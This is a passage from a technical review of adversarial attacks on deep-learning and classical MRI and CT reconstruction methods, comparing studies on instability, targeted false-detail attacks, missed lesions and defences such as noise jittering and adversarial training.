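Deep MRI, an unrolled network, recovered symbols and letters absent from its training data, but perturbations almost invisible to the eye ruined its output, so one kind of robustness is weak evidence of another. Antun and colleagues stopped the search for perturbations after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps to get three of increasing size. The largest distorted the heart so badly that a clinician would reject the image. The smallest is more dangerous in practice because it produced artefacts that could pass for anatomy.

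AUTOMAP failed differently, with output that looked noisy, as ordinary MRI scans often do. A faint heart symbol in the brain image gradually disappeared as the perturbation grew. The artefacts were also clearly different when the objective measured the change from the true image instead of from the network's clean output.

For Deep MRI, Antun and colleagues also took the smallest perturbation and added random noise with a quarter of its L2 norm. The artefact remained, so the attack does not depend on exact pixel values. However, the input still contained the whole original perturbation, so this experiment doesn't show that random noise alone would cause the artefact.

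Antun and colleagues included classical compressed-sensing methods to check whether the instability came from the networks or from the ill-conditioning of the scan. Because the classical reconstructions barely changed, the researchers attributed the instability to deep learning. But they had optimised every perturbation against a network, so the comparison tested only whether those perturbations transferred to the classical methods. Perturbations optimised against the classical methods might have done more harm.

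### The same attack on a classical method

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, ran that missing experiment. They attacked total-variation reconstruction and neural networks with the same objective:

maximise ‖f(Ex + w) − x‖₂ subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ η

Here w is a perturbation of the measurements and η is a strict limit on its L2 norm. The attack takes gradient steps using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, and projects w back inside the limit after each step. Genzel and colleagues ran the search from several random starts and kept the result with the largest reconstruction error.

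The output of total variation reconstruction is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula, so they computed a gradient by differentiating through the iterations of a solver. Thousands of iterations would have needed too much memory, so they started the solver near the solution and differentiated through a shorter run, which makes the gradient approximate.

The comparison tends to favour total variation. The attack on it used 250 steps in one MRI simulation, against 1,000 for the networks, and 15 steps in CT, against 500. Genzel and colleagues also adjusted the regularisation of total variation to the noise level, whereas each network used the same weights at all levels.

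Their most realistic test used knee images from fastMRI. They simulated a single-coil scan that recorded 50 radial lines, about 17% of k-space, and used 250 attack steps for every method. The table shows the L2 norm of the error as a percentage of the norm of the true image, averaged over 30 images. The noise levels are percentages of the norm of the measurements. Tiramisu is a network related to the U-Net, with more densely connected layers.

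| Method | No noise | 1% attack | 2.5% attack | 2.5% random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 10.34% | 12.96% | 8.65% |
| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.67% | 9.84% | 8.27% |
| Tiramisu | 7.97% | 8.58% | 10.16% | 8.07% |
| Unrolled network | 7.08% | 7.67% | 9.20% | 7.22% |

The attack raised the error of total variation by 4.6 percentage points and that of the U-Net by 1.7. The unrolled network had a slightly larger increase than the U-Net but remained the most accurate at every noise level.

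Knee images do not fit the assumption behind total variation very well, so Genzel and colleagues also tested one-dimensional signals made of flat steps, for which total variation is ideal. Without noise, total variation recovered these signals exactly, while the unrolled network had an error of 0.45%. Once the attack reached 0.5% of the size of the measurements, the network was more accurate, with an error of 0.93% compared with 1.66% for total variation.

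On simulated images of ellipses, an 8% attack on MRI measurements produced an error of 20.7% for total variation and 19.0% for the unrolled network. With random noise of the same strength, the errors were 5.5% and 2.5%. Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between worst-case and random noise as comparable for learned and classical methods. The differences are similar, about 15 points for total variation and 16 for the network, but the error under attack was 3.8 times as high as under random noise for total variation and 7.6 times as high for the network. Testing with random noise alone would therefore be more misleading for the network than for total variation.

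Perturbations made for the unrolled network also produced ellipse-shaped artefacts when Genzel and colleagues used total variation to reconstruct the perturbed measurements. They infer that these measurements contained the false ellipses and that the network reconstructed them faithfully. Perturbations made for total variation did not transfer to the networks. In the experiments by Antun and colleagues, however, perturbations made for the networks did not affect the classical methods, which suggests a weakness in those networks.

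### Training noise and sampling pattern

Genzel and colleagues suspect that many unstable networks were trained only on clean measurements. They call this an inverse crime, a term for testing a method on simulated data that fit its own model too perfectly. Standard MRI training data have the same flaw. Researchers usually compute the reference image from a full scan, then delete part of the same k-space data to create the input, so the remaining measurements agree exactly with the reference image, including its noise.

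As a remedy, they propose jittering, which adds fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training. In a test with handwritten digits, an unrolled network trained without jittering broke down when the attack reached about 15% of the measurements, while the version trained with jittering did not. However, a lack of noise in training cannot explain every failure. Antun and colleagues report that the attack succeeded against AUTOMAP even though its training data contained white noise.

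Robustness also depends on the sampling pattern. Most of the MRI results from Genzel and colleagues use radial lines, but the fastMRI benchmark skips parallel lines. When they switched to the benchmark's pattern at R = 4, attacks produced line-shaped artefacts with both total variation and a Tiramisu network. The scan recorded 23% of k-space instead of 17%, so the amount of data does not explain the loss of robustness. Skipping parallel lines leaves a group of similarly oriented features poorly measured, and a small perturbation can then create or alter them. The favourable fastMRI figures from Genzel and colleagues therefore apply to an easier sampling pattern than the usual one.

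Automatic diagnosis can be unreliable even when the reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to each reconstruction method and attacked the combination. Accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations but fell to zero as the perturbations grew, although the reconstructed digits in their examples were still easy to read. This happened with both total variation and the networks. The failure came from the classifier, so improving the reconstruction would not have fixed it.

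### CT

In an early CT study, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed that distorting a network's input can make small features disappear. The study used limited-angle tomography, in which the X-ray source covers only part of the usual arc. Genzel and colleagues object that provably no method can reliably recover some parts of a limited-angle image, because an edge leaves a clear trace in the data only if some ray runs along it. They also object that the distortion did not correspond to noise in the measurements.

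Antun and colleagues used gradient ascent on Med 50, a network that cleans up images produced by filtered back-projection, the standard fast reconstruction method for CT. They had trouble finding step sizes that worked. The exact gradient requires the transpose of the Radon transform, which smears each projection back across the image, producing a very blurred result. Replacing the transpose with filtered back-projection solved the problem. The search then no longer followed the true gradient of its objective, but it still found perturbations that caused clear artefacts in the output.

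Med 50 was nevertheless less fragile than the three MRI networks they attacked. They point out that this is surprising in one respect, because inverting the Radon transform is less stable than inverting the Fourier transform. The attack domain may explain the result, since perturbing the full image hides ill-conditioning that an attack on the sinogram could exploit.

Genzel and colleagues attacked the sinogram in a simulated scan of ellipses from 60 angles. With a perturbation of 1%, a U-Net trained with jittering produced sharp images with almost no visible error. A U-Net trained without jittering amplified distortions that were barely visible after filtered back-projection. Under the strongest attack, even the jittered network showed false ellipses, but these were already present in the image it received. Computing gradients through the Radon transform took so long that the study shows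 only example images for CT, with no averages over a test set.

Neither Antun and colleagues nor Genzel and colleagues used FGSM for CT. Their attacks are untargeted and iterative, which makes them closer to the basic iterative method than to the least-likely-class attack, but their steps use the gradient's values instead of only its signs.

### FGSM on multi-coil MRI

Except for those on MRI-VN, the MRI results so far come from single-coil scans, which clinics rarely use. Zhang and colleagues tested FGSM on multi-coil fastMRI data from 3-tesla scanners, with 15 coils for the knee and 16 for the brain. At R = 4, they kept 24 lines at the centre of k-space and skipped lines elsewhere either at regular intervals or at random.

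The perturbation went into the zero-filled image, with ε at 1/255 of its largest value. The main target was CG-SENSE, a version of SENSE that uses conjugate gradients (CG), an iterative method for solving linear equations. Zhang and colleagues wrote out ten CG steps one after another, so FGSM needs a single backward pass through all ten. The experiments covered four methods:

- **CG-SENSE:** The perturbation came from the method's own gradient, with a separate attack for each sampling pattern.
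- **GRAPPA:** This method works in k-space, so Zhang and colleagues converted the CG-SENSE perturbation for regular sampling into measurements. They computed the weights for filling the gaps from clean central lines.
- **Compressed sensing:** They reused the CG-SENSE perturbation for random sampling. The penalty was the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, of the image's wavelet coefficients.
- **Unrolled network:** A network trained on 300 slices alternated a learned correction with CG steps for data consistency. The attack used the gradient of the whole network and the same loss as in training, which combines L1 and L2 errors in k-space.

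At R = 4, all four methods failed with visible artefacts, although the perturbed input looked the same as the original. GRAPPA and compressed sensing each failed on a perturbation made for a different method. When an attack transfers this well between different algorithms, the likely cause is something they share, in this case the forward operator.

CG-SENSE and GRAPPA withstood the perturbations at R = 2, but Zhang and colleagues did not attack compressed sensing or the unrolled network at this lower acceleration. The evidence is better for CG-SENSE than for GRAPPA, because GRAPPA was again tested only with a perturbation made for another method.

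#### Which part of the network fails

To find the source of the damage in the unrolled network, Zhang and colleagues took the perturbation made for the whole network and passed it once through each type of component. The learned correction changed its output only slightly, but the data-consistency step produced major artefacts. That step computes

x = (EᴴE + μI)⁻¹(z + μu)

where z is the zero-filled image, u is the output of the learned correction, and μ sets how far the result may follow u instead of the data. If the scan detects an image pattern with singular value σ, the step multiplies a perturbation of that pattern by 1/(σ² + μ). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the factor is 50. Raising μ to 0.1 lowers it to 9. Zhang and colleagues accordingly suggest choosing networks with a larger μ, although they did not test this.

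The single-pass test locates the first large amplification, but it does not rule out the learned correction as a source of error. In later rounds of the complete network, the correction receives an image that already contains strong artefacts and fails to remove them. A perturbation designed for the learned correction might also have damaged it more than this one did.

#### Limits of the evidence

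Zhang and colleagues present their results as example images, without average errors or a count of failed scans. The attack works on those examples, but readers can't rank the four methods or tell how typical the failures are. The attack also needs a reference image.

The choice of parameters also matters. In a shorter conference version of the study, Zhang and colleagues note that they ran compressed sensing with the same settings on clean and attacked data. They had picked those settings by eye to give the best clean image, so the settings may have regularised perturbed images too little. Genzel and colleagues instead adjusted total variation to the amount of noise.

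### One step or many

None of these three studies runs FGSM and an iterative attack on the same network with the same budget, so they don't directly measure how much more reconstruction error an iterative attack can cause. Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient once, whereas the attacks by Genzel and colleagues take up to 1,000 steps and restart from several random points.

For CG-SENSE, one FGSM step should already be a fairly strong attack. Suppose measurement noise is the only cause of error in the clean reconstruction, and the solver has fully converged. For an image pattern with singular value σ, the typical error is then proportional to 1/σ. Backpropagating this error to the zero-filled image divides it by σ², so the gradient is proportional to 1/σ³. A pattern that the scan detects ten times more weakly than another therefore gets 1,000 times the weight. The noise thus steers FGSM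 towards the most weakly detected patterns, although keeping only the gradient's signs discards part of this information. In practice, ten CG steps do not fully invert the weakest patterns, which reduces the effect.

This makes the result at R = 2 more credible for CG-SENSE. If some pattern were still very badly conditioned, some sign of it would probably have appeared under FGSM. The result is not a guarantee, because an iterative attack could still do more damage.

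A neural network's clean error consists largely of lost detail and smoothing, and may not resemble the patterns that the network amplifies most. FGSM is therefore more likely to start in a poor direction, which leaves more room for repeated steps to improve the attack. In segmentation, the basic iterative method degraded PSPNet's performance on Pascal VOC far more than FGSM did. Reconstruction networks may behave differently, but FGSM alone is not a demanding test of robustness.

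### Are learned methods less stable?

Antun and colleagues consider the instabilities they found exclusive to neural networks. Genzel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that in every setting they tried, some networks are at least as robust as total variation. According to *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that L1 minimisation, the basis of compressed sensing, is also sensitive to small perturbations, and that the networks were in fact more robust. Zhang and colleagues do not rank the methods but show that classical ones can fail as well. The three studies described above differ in several ways that affect the answer:

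| Study | Perturbation added to | Limit on size | Coils in MRI | Attack on classical methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | Mostly the full image | Penalty on L2 norm | Mostly one | Borrowed from the networks |
| Genzel and colleagues | Measurements | Strict L2 limit | One | Direct |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero-filled image | Strict L∞ limit | 15 or 16 | Direct for CG-SENSE, borrowed for the others |

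The last column explains much of the disagreement. Showing that a classical method is about as stable as a network requires attacking the classical method directly, which Antun and colleagues did not do. Their results are still evidence that particular networks are unstable, but they do not establish that classical methods are free of the problem.

In single-coil MRI with a Fourier transform scaled to preserve the L2 norm, attacks on the image and on the measurements are almost equally powerful under an L2 limit, apart from the restriction to real-valued images in some studies. This is because all singular values of the measurement operator E are either 1 or 0. Every measurement perturbation w therefore matches an image perturbation r = Eᴴw with the same L2 norm, and every image perturbation r produces a measurement perturbation Er whose L2 norm is no larger than that of r.

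With several coils, the singular values vary, so the domain of the perturbation matters, as it does in CT. This may be why the classical method stayed stable in the 15-coil test by Antun and colleagues, while CG-SENSE failed when Zhang and colleagues perturbed the zero-filled image.

The strengths of the attacks are hard to compare because the studies use different norms. Zhang and colleagues allow each value of the zero-filled image to change by up to 0.39% of the peak. If the root-mean-square brightness is a quarter of the peak, the perturbation has up to about 1.6% of the image's L2 norm. This is within the range of up to 2.5% that Genzel and colleagues used for knee scans, but their percentages refer to the measurements. Converted into a change in the measurements, the attack by Zhang and colleagues may have been far stronger than its percentage suggests.

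The outcome also depends on which networks are tested. Antun and colleagues tested published designs, mostly with weights from the original developers, whereas Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks themselves and added noise during training. The latter explicitly do not claim that every network is stable, and they leave out generative models. Heckel and colleagues caution that comparisons between reconstruction algorithms depend on the problem setup and the metrics, and this seems to apply to robustness too.

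On this evidence, instability is not unique to neural networks. With several coils and high acceleration, the scan itself can cause both classical and learned methods to fail. In single-coil scans, some networks are much more fragile than they need to be, and adding noise during training (jittering) can partly correct this. None of these studies compares well-tuned classical methods with jittered networks under direct, iterative attacks on multi-coil data, the comparison that matters most for clinics.

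Even then, average error would not settle the question. In the knee images from Genzel and colleagues, strong attacks made total variation reconstruction blur fine detail, which they compare to an oil painting. The networks kept the image sharp and left the central region largely unchanged, but added tiny vessel-like structures to the surrounding fat. The networks had lower average error, but a radiologist would notice the blur more easily than a few extra vessels.

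## Experiments that aim at a chosen region or false detail

An attack that only maximises error does not control what the damaged image looks like. The least-likely-class attack chooses a wrong answer in advance and steers the network towards it, and a few studies have tried something comparable on MRI reconstruction. Buğday and colleagues come closest, because they choose a complete target image, the clean reconstruction with a false detail drawn on it. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, choose only a region, such as an injured ligament, and let the attack distort it in any way. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, look for small details that are present in the full image but disappear in the reconstruction.

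### A white line as the target

Buğday and colleagues start from the clean reconstruction f(z) of the k-space data z and draw a short white line at its centre. The result is the target image y_t. A mask m is 1 on the pixels of the line and 0 elsewhere. If |m| is the number of pixels in the line and N the number in the whole image, the attack minimises

L(δ) = ‖m ⊙ (f(z + δ) − y_t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (f(z + δ) − f(z))‖² / (N − |m|)

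where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The first term falls as the line appears, and the second rises if anything else changes. The search works as follows:

1. Compute the clean reconstruction f(z).
2. Draw each value of δ at random between −ε and ε.
3. Add δ to the real part of the k-space data and leave the imaginary part alone. According to the pseudocode, also clip the new real part to the range from 0 to 1.
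4. Reconstruct an image from the altered data and compute L.
5. If L is the lowest value so far, store δ.
6. Replace δ by δ − α·sign(gradient of L with respect to δ).
7. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
8. Go back to step 3 until 150 rounds are complete, then return the stored δ.

Steps 6 and 7 use the update rule of the least-likely-class attack, with a target image instead of a target class. The budget ε is 10⁻⁶ and the step size α is 10⁻⁷, so a value can cross its whole allowed range in 20 updates, which leaves plenty of updates for it to settle.

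Without the division by pixel counts, a line covering 80 of 102,400 pixels would make up less than 0.1% of the image that the loss compares. With it, an error on the line adds 1,279 times as much to the loss as the same error elsewhere. The drawback is that the loss can fall even when the attack does a lot of damage outside the line. Before the attack, L equals t², where t is the contrast between the line and the tissue it covers. If an attack draws the line perfectly but adds a typical error of 0.9t everywhere else, L still falls. For a white line on grey tissue, 0.9t can exceed the typical brightness of the image.

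### Scores before and after reconstruction

The experiments attacked the public trained versions of the U-Net and the E2E-VarNet, using knee and brain scans from fastMRI. There was no trained E2E-VarNet for single-coil knee scans. The table gives average scores comparing the clean and attacked versions, first for the zero-filled input and then for the reconstruction. NRMSE is the normalised root-mean-square error, commonly the L2 norm of the difference divided by the L2 norm of the original image.

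| Network and scans | PSNR, inputs | PSNR, outputs | NRMSE, inputs | NRMSE, outputs | SSIM, inputs | SSIM, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.60 | 34.24 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.35 | 28.48 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.72 | 26.00 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 | 31.70 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
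| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 | 41.72 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On brain scans, the inputs changed by similarly small amounts for both networks, but the SSIM between outputs was 0.68 for the U-Net and 0.98 for the E2E-VarNet. Neither network did clearly better on knee scans, where the E2E-VarNet had better PSNR and SSIM but worse NRMSE.

None of these scores shows whether the line appeared. The 7 by 7 SSIM window overlaps a line 2 pixels wide and 40 long at only 368 positions. Even if SSIM dropped to zero at all of them, the average over 102,400 pixels would stay above 0.996. The U-Net's 0.68 therefore comes almost entirely from damage outside the line, which the second term of the loss was meant to prevent. The E2E-VarNet's 0.98 could mean either a fairly precise insertion or no visible line. Buğday and colleagues do not report the first term of the loss before and after the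 attack, which would measure the insertion directly.

The attack's effect also varied widely between images. For the U-Net on brain scans, the standard deviation was 0.34 for SSIM and 1.07 for NRMSE, so the attack probably ruined some images and barely changed others. This may be why Buğday and colleagues found the false structures less severe in brains than in knees when they looked at example images, although the U-Net's average scores were worst for brains.

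### The scale of the data

Whether a budget of 10⁻⁶ is small depends on the scale of the numbers it is added to. According to a reply to crsanderford in *What is the original bit depth of images in the dataset?*, a thread on the fastMRI code site, the integers from a scanner usually have no meaning of their own, and each vendor scales them differently. Some researchers rescale the data before using them. *K-band* (2023), for example, normalises each fastMRI slice to its 95th percentile.

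The scores in the table allow a rough estimate of the image's brightness scale in this experiment. If the Fourier transform preserves the L2 norm, changing each k-space value in a single-coil scan by at most 10⁻⁶ changes the image by a root-mean-square of at most 10⁻⁶ per pixel. An NRMSE of 1% then implies a typical brightness of about 10⁻⁴, and the PSNR of 55.6 dB implies a peak of about 6 × 10⁻⁴. If the peak had been 1, the PSNR would have been at least 120 dB. For several coils, the estimate has the same order of magnitude.

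So the perturbation is 1% or 2% of the zero-filled image. That is small, but similar to the 1% and 2.5% attacks of Genzel and colleagues on knee measurements, and far larger than one part in a million.

The loss also has to be judged relative to the image's brightness. A loss of 10⁻⁸ does not show that the rest of the image survived, although Buğday and colleagues called final values of around 10⁻⁸ or less negligible and took them as a sign of success. If the typical brightness is 10⁻⁴, an entirely black reconstruction would have a squared error of only about 10⁻⁸ per pixel. The U-Net's brain images, with an NRMSE of 0.76, would have an error of about 0.6 × 10⁻⁸.

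The final loss may be more informative about the line itself. If the line had the peak brightness and covered tissue at 2 × 10⁻⁴, the loss would have started at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and a final value of 10⁻⁸ would mean that at least three quarters of the line's contrast was present. For a fainter line, the same final value would guarantee a smaller share of the contrast.

The clip in step 3 would set the negative real parts, about half of the total, to zero. That would remove around a quarter of the signal's energy, a change of about 50% in the L2 norm. The inputs in the table differ by only 1% or 2%, so the scored inputs cannot have gone through this clip. The search might still have used it, because the algorithm returns only δ and the scores compare z with z + δ. In that case, the search would have tuned δ to a badly damaged scan, and a corrected attack would probably do better. The public code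 should show whether the search used the clip, which is unclear from the pseudocode.

Multi-coil scans looked more vulnerable than single-coil ones, which Buğday and colleagues suggest is because an attacker can spread the perturbation across the coils. According to the figures in *K-band*, a raw multi-coil slice can have 640 by 372 values for each of 15 coils, or 3.6 million in all. However, the same ε also produced a stronger attack on multi-coil scans. For the U-Net on knees, the input PSNR was 5 dB lower with several coils, so the input error was 1.8 times as large relative to the peak. This may explain part of the difference between single-coil and multi-coil knees.

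### Plausibility and detection

In example images of successful attacks, Buğday and colleagues marked the regions they believed contained false structures. In brain images, these resembled extra sulci, the grooves on the brain's surface. In knee images, the shape of the joint changed, often far from the line. They conclude that the distortions are biologically plausible and could mislead an expert, but this is their own judgement rather than a radiologist's. A white line also doesn't look like a convincing injury. As a better test, they propose copying real lesions from other patients' scans into the target image.

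They also infer that ordinary noise can easily cause such hallucinations, but they did not test the networks on random noise of the same size for comparison.

They tried to detect the attack, assuming that a hospital has the k-space data but no clean copy. For every scan, they computed a total-variation reconstruction, which they expected to be free of hallucinations, and compared it with the network's output by PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM. If the attack moved the output away from this classical reconstruction, attacked scans should score worse, and a threshold could flag them. But the score distributions for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely. The only exception was an odd peak near 10% in the SSIM for the U-Net on brain scans.

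This could have several causes. Total variation and a network already disagree on clean scans, partly because total variation removes texture, so the change caused by the attack has to stand out against that disagreement. A score averaged over the image would miss a single false line anyway. Total variation may also reproduce part of the false detail, as it did with Genzel and colleagues' ellipses.

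The failure is evidence against this detector, but weaker evidence against others, such as one that compares small patches. However, the attack was not designed to evade detection. Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a neural detector because attackers have repeatedly adapted to such detectors. They call instead for methods with provable guarantees. *Training-Free Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes a different approach, based on cyclic consistency.

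### Attacks on annotated knee injuries

Morshuis and colleagues had a radiologist among their collaborators and aimed at places where the knee really was injured. The fastMRI+ dataset supplies boxes around such findings. Let S be a mask that is 1 inside the box, k the full k-space data, M the operation that drops the skipped lines, and x the reference image. The attack then solves

maximise ‖S ⊙ (f(M(k + w)) − x)‖₂ subject to ‖wᵢ‖₂ ≤ η‖kᵢ‖₂ for every coil i

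This attack targets a chosen region but not a specific error, since any large error inside the box counts as success. It needs the reference image. The search takes ten PGD steps, each of which adds the gradient itself instead of its signs and rescales w to stay within the limit. Each coil has its own limit, whereas earlier attacks set one limit for the whole measurement.

Morshuis and colleagues used a U-Net and an E2E-VarNet, and trained both from scratch because the public versions had been trained on the validation scans. To fit the networks into 11 GB of graphics memory, they cut the E2E-VarNet from 12 rounds to 8 and halved the number of channels in its U-Nets and in the separate U-Net. They expect the full-size networks to behave similarly but have not shown it.

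They tested noise levels η of up to 2.5% at R = 4 and R = 8. The E2E-VarNet had a higher SSIM than the U-Net in the injured regions throughout, but both networks' SSIM fell about equally steeply as η grew. This surprised them because the E2E-VarNet enforces data consistency, although here the data include the perturbation.

Genzel and colleagues found the central part of the knee largely intact under an attack that maximised the error over the whole image. With the same objective, Morshuis and colleagues also saw little change in the injured region. When their attack targeted only that region, the same noise level did much more harm there. Damaging a ligament adds little to the error over the whole image, so a whole-image attack that leaves the ligament intact is poor evidence that the ligament is safe.

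A senior radiologist helped to interpret the images. At R = 8 with 2% noise, one knee had a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, which runs through the middle of the joint. In the attacked U-Net reconstruction the ligament looked thickened and swollen, which a doctor could mistake for an acute injury. The attacked E2E-VarNet reconstruction suggested an old tear. In another knee the ligament was ruptured, and the attack made it look more uniform and better defined, so a doctor could miss the rupture. No term in the loss specifically favoured a healthy-looking ligament. These readings are more credible than a judgement by computer scientists, but they come from one radiologist looking at a few selected images, and they don't measure how often the attacks would change a diagnosis.

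Morshuis and colleagues measured the noise in the background of the input images and found that their perturbations were about as strong as the thermal noise of a normal scan. The strength of the attack is therefore realistic, but this does not make its particular pattern likely, because the attack picks the worst of a vast number of equally strong patterns.

#### Rotation

The other attack by Morshuis and colleagues simulates a patient lying at a slightly different angle, and that angle is the only number to choose. For each angle, they rotated the data, dropped the skipped lines, reconstructed the image, rotated it back and measured the error in the injured region. They tried every angle from −5° to 5° in steps of 0.1° and kept the one with the largest error.

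Rotation lowered the SSIM less than adversarial noise did, as expected from an attack that can vary only the angle. But at −4.9° and R = 8, the U-Net made a mildly sprained ligament look fuzzy, which could lead a doctor to diagnose a tear. Rotating the full data by the same angle hardly changed the image, so the rotation alone did not cause the fuzziness. The SSIM changed continuously with the angle and dropped substantially over a range of angles. A patient could easily lie at one of these angles, so rotation is more worrying than adversarial noise in ordinary clinical use.

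### Features that the network leaves out

Cheng and colleagues began by asking why strong networks had missed a meniscal tear in the fastMRI challenge, a public competition. They considered two explanations. Skipping part of k-space might remove all information about a small feature, or the information might survive in weakened form and the network might fail to use it because such features are rare in its training data.

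To find out, they inserted synthetic features into knee images and searched for those that the network failed to reconstruct. They call them false-negative adversarial features. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, continued the work and added tests on real lesions. Each test feature is a visible, randomly shaped patch of 10 connected pixels in the central 120 by 120 pixels of the image. If d is the patch and U(d) is what remains of it in the zero-filled image after undersampling, the attack maximises

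‖T ⊙ (f(z + U(d)) − (x + d))‖² / ‖T ⊙ (x + d)‖²

Here z is the zero-filled image and T is a mask that covers the patch and a 5-pixel margin around it. The margin catches patches that blend into their surroundings. The correct output is x + d rather than x, because the patch is supposed to be there. This attack changes the correct output and looks for cases where the network fails to reproduce the change, whereas an ordinary attack keeps the correct output fixed and tries to move the network's output away from it.

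The network cannot be differentiated with respect to a patch's location, so gradient signs cannot guide the choice of location. One option is to estimate the derivative of the loss L with respect to each coordinate p by finite differences, as (L(p + h/2) − L(p − h/2)) / h. Random search proved more effective. For each image, Calivá and colleagues tried 11 random patches and kept the one with the largest loss. They counted the attack as successful if the loss exceeded 0.25, since patches with a loss above that value had visibly disappeared. Some patches with a lower loss may have disappeared too.

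The scans were single-coil knees, and the networks were a U-Net and I-RIM, an iterative network that had won the single-coil part of the challenge. Calivá and colleagues then retrained both, either on synthetic patches or on real lesions that a radiologist had marked. The success rates of the attack were:

| Network | R = 4 | R = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| U-Net, retrained on synthetic patches | 3.4% | 13.4% |
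| U-Net, retrained on real lesions | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| I-RIM | 10.6% | 91.0% |
| I-RIM, retrained on synthetic patches | 0.01% | 2.9% |
| I-RIM, retrained on real lesions | 17.4% | 92.8% |

An attack counts as a success if the network loses at least one of 11 patches, so these rates don't measure the share of all features that the networks miss. If the 11 trials were independent, the original U-Net at R = 4 would lose about 18% of random patches and I-RIM about 1%. Cheng and colleagues also gave I-RIM the patches that the U-Net had lost, and 89.5% of these attacks succeeded. This figure probably refers to the higher acceleration, R = 8, because it fits I-RIM's results there much better than those at R = 4.

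#### Lost information or a blind network

In over 99% of cases the patch left a measurable trace in the undersampled data, which Calivá and colleagues take as evidence that undersampling had not erased the patch. This check is easy to pass, because a patch of 10 pixels spreads its signal over nearly all spatial frequencies. Even a scan at R = 8 records some of that signal, but it may still be too little to reconstruct the patch. The size of the trace was also only weakly correlated with the success of the attack (−0.14).

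Retraining gives better evidence because the retrained U-Net received the same input data as the original. At R = 4, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 88.9% to 3.4%. The data must therefore have contained enough information for a network trained on such patches to reconstruct them, but the original network had learned to ignore them.

#### Retraining and real lesions

Retraining uses new synthetic patches that random search generates during training. The loss adds the error around each patch, weighted by 10, to the ordinary loss for the whole image. The U-Net was trained only on 10-pixel patches, because its training did not converge with larger ones, while I-RIM was trained on patches of 10 to 1,000 pixels. Retraining barely changed ordinary image quality. For example, the U-Net's PSNR at R = 4 fell from 31.85 to 31.78 dB.

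The benefit almost vanished on real lesions. Calivá and colleagues computed the squared error inside the radiologist's boxes, divided by the squared norm of the reference. At R = 4, the error rose slightly for the U-Net, from 0.0521 to 0.0528, and fell slightly for I-RIM, from 0.0465 to 0.0457. At R = 8, the U-Net improved for most types of lesion and I-RIM did not improve overall. Retraining on real lesions worked better for I-RIM, lowering the error to 0.0423 at R = 4 and from 0.0709 to 0.0642 at R = 8. As the table shows, it did nothing to prevent the loss of synthetic patches, so a network can evidently reconstruct one type of small feature well and still lose another.

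The paper's headline result is a 4.8% reduction in false negatives, apparently a relative figure, for a classifier that examined small patches of the reconstructed images for lesions. With the U-Net at R = 8 and patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the classifier missed 39.9% of the patches with lesions before retraining and 38.0% afterwards. The difference between the classifications was not statistically significant.

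The classifier also makes errors of its own, missing 21.6% of these patches even in images from full scans. With smaller patches at R = 4, it found more lesions in the U-Net's images than in the full scans (89.7% against 86.1%) but also raised more false alarms, so reconstruction had changed how readily it reported a lesion. The radiologist who inspected the images saw only slight improvements.

Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Are deep learning MR reconstruction models robust against adversarial attacks?*, tested three reconstruction methods on unfamiliar lesions without searching for the worst case. They found that a network built around a model of the scan was more robust to new lesions than networks that learn the reconstruction from data alone. I-RIM's advantage over the U-Net at R = 4 is consistent with this, but the advantage disappears at R = 8.

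### Too little response and too much

Missing a feature and being unstable to noise are opposite errors. An unstable method turns a slight change in the measurements into a large change in the image, while a method that misses a feature returns almost the same image despite a real change in the measurements. For example, a program that produced the same image of an average knee for every patient would be perfectly stable but would miss every injury.

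The two-pixel scan shows how closely the errors are connected. A lesion that raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1 leaves the first measurement unchanged and raises the second by 0.01. The exact inverse recovers the lesion in full. Tikhonov regularisation with μ = 0.01 reduced the damage from an attack to about a fifth, but it also reduces the lesion to about a fifth, from (0.1, −0.1) to (0.023, −0.019).

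If the patient is instead healthy and noise raises the second measurement by 0.01, the scanner records the same data as for the patient with the lesion. The exact inverse then shows a lesion that does not exist, and the regularised method shows a faint one. No method can reconstruct both patients correctly from these measurements, so it can only favour the more common case.

A network can respond weakly to some changes and strongly to others. The U-Net design has shown both faults in separate experiments. It often dropped a visible 10-pixel patch in tests by Calivá and colleagues, and it distorted whole brain images after a 1% perturbation in tests by Buğday and colleagues.

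Training on synthetic patches teaches a network to respond to small details, while the other remedy, training with random noise, teaches it to disregard small changes. Calivá and colleagues did not attack their retrained networks with imperceptible noise, so it is unknown whether becoming more sensitive to small details made those networks less stable.

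## Tests of defences

Adversarial training, the best-known defence for classifiers, trains a network on inputs altered by the most harmful small change an attack can find, rather than by random noise. Researchers have adapted it to reconstruction. They have also tried averaging over noisy copies of the image inside the network, searching for more robust network designs, and repairing the input before the final reconstruction.

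### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another. For the current weights θ, it looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to each scan's reconstruction. It then adjusts θ to reduce that damage. If z is the network's input, x the reference image and L the loss, the simpler form is

min_θ mean [ max_δ L(f(z + δ), x) ]

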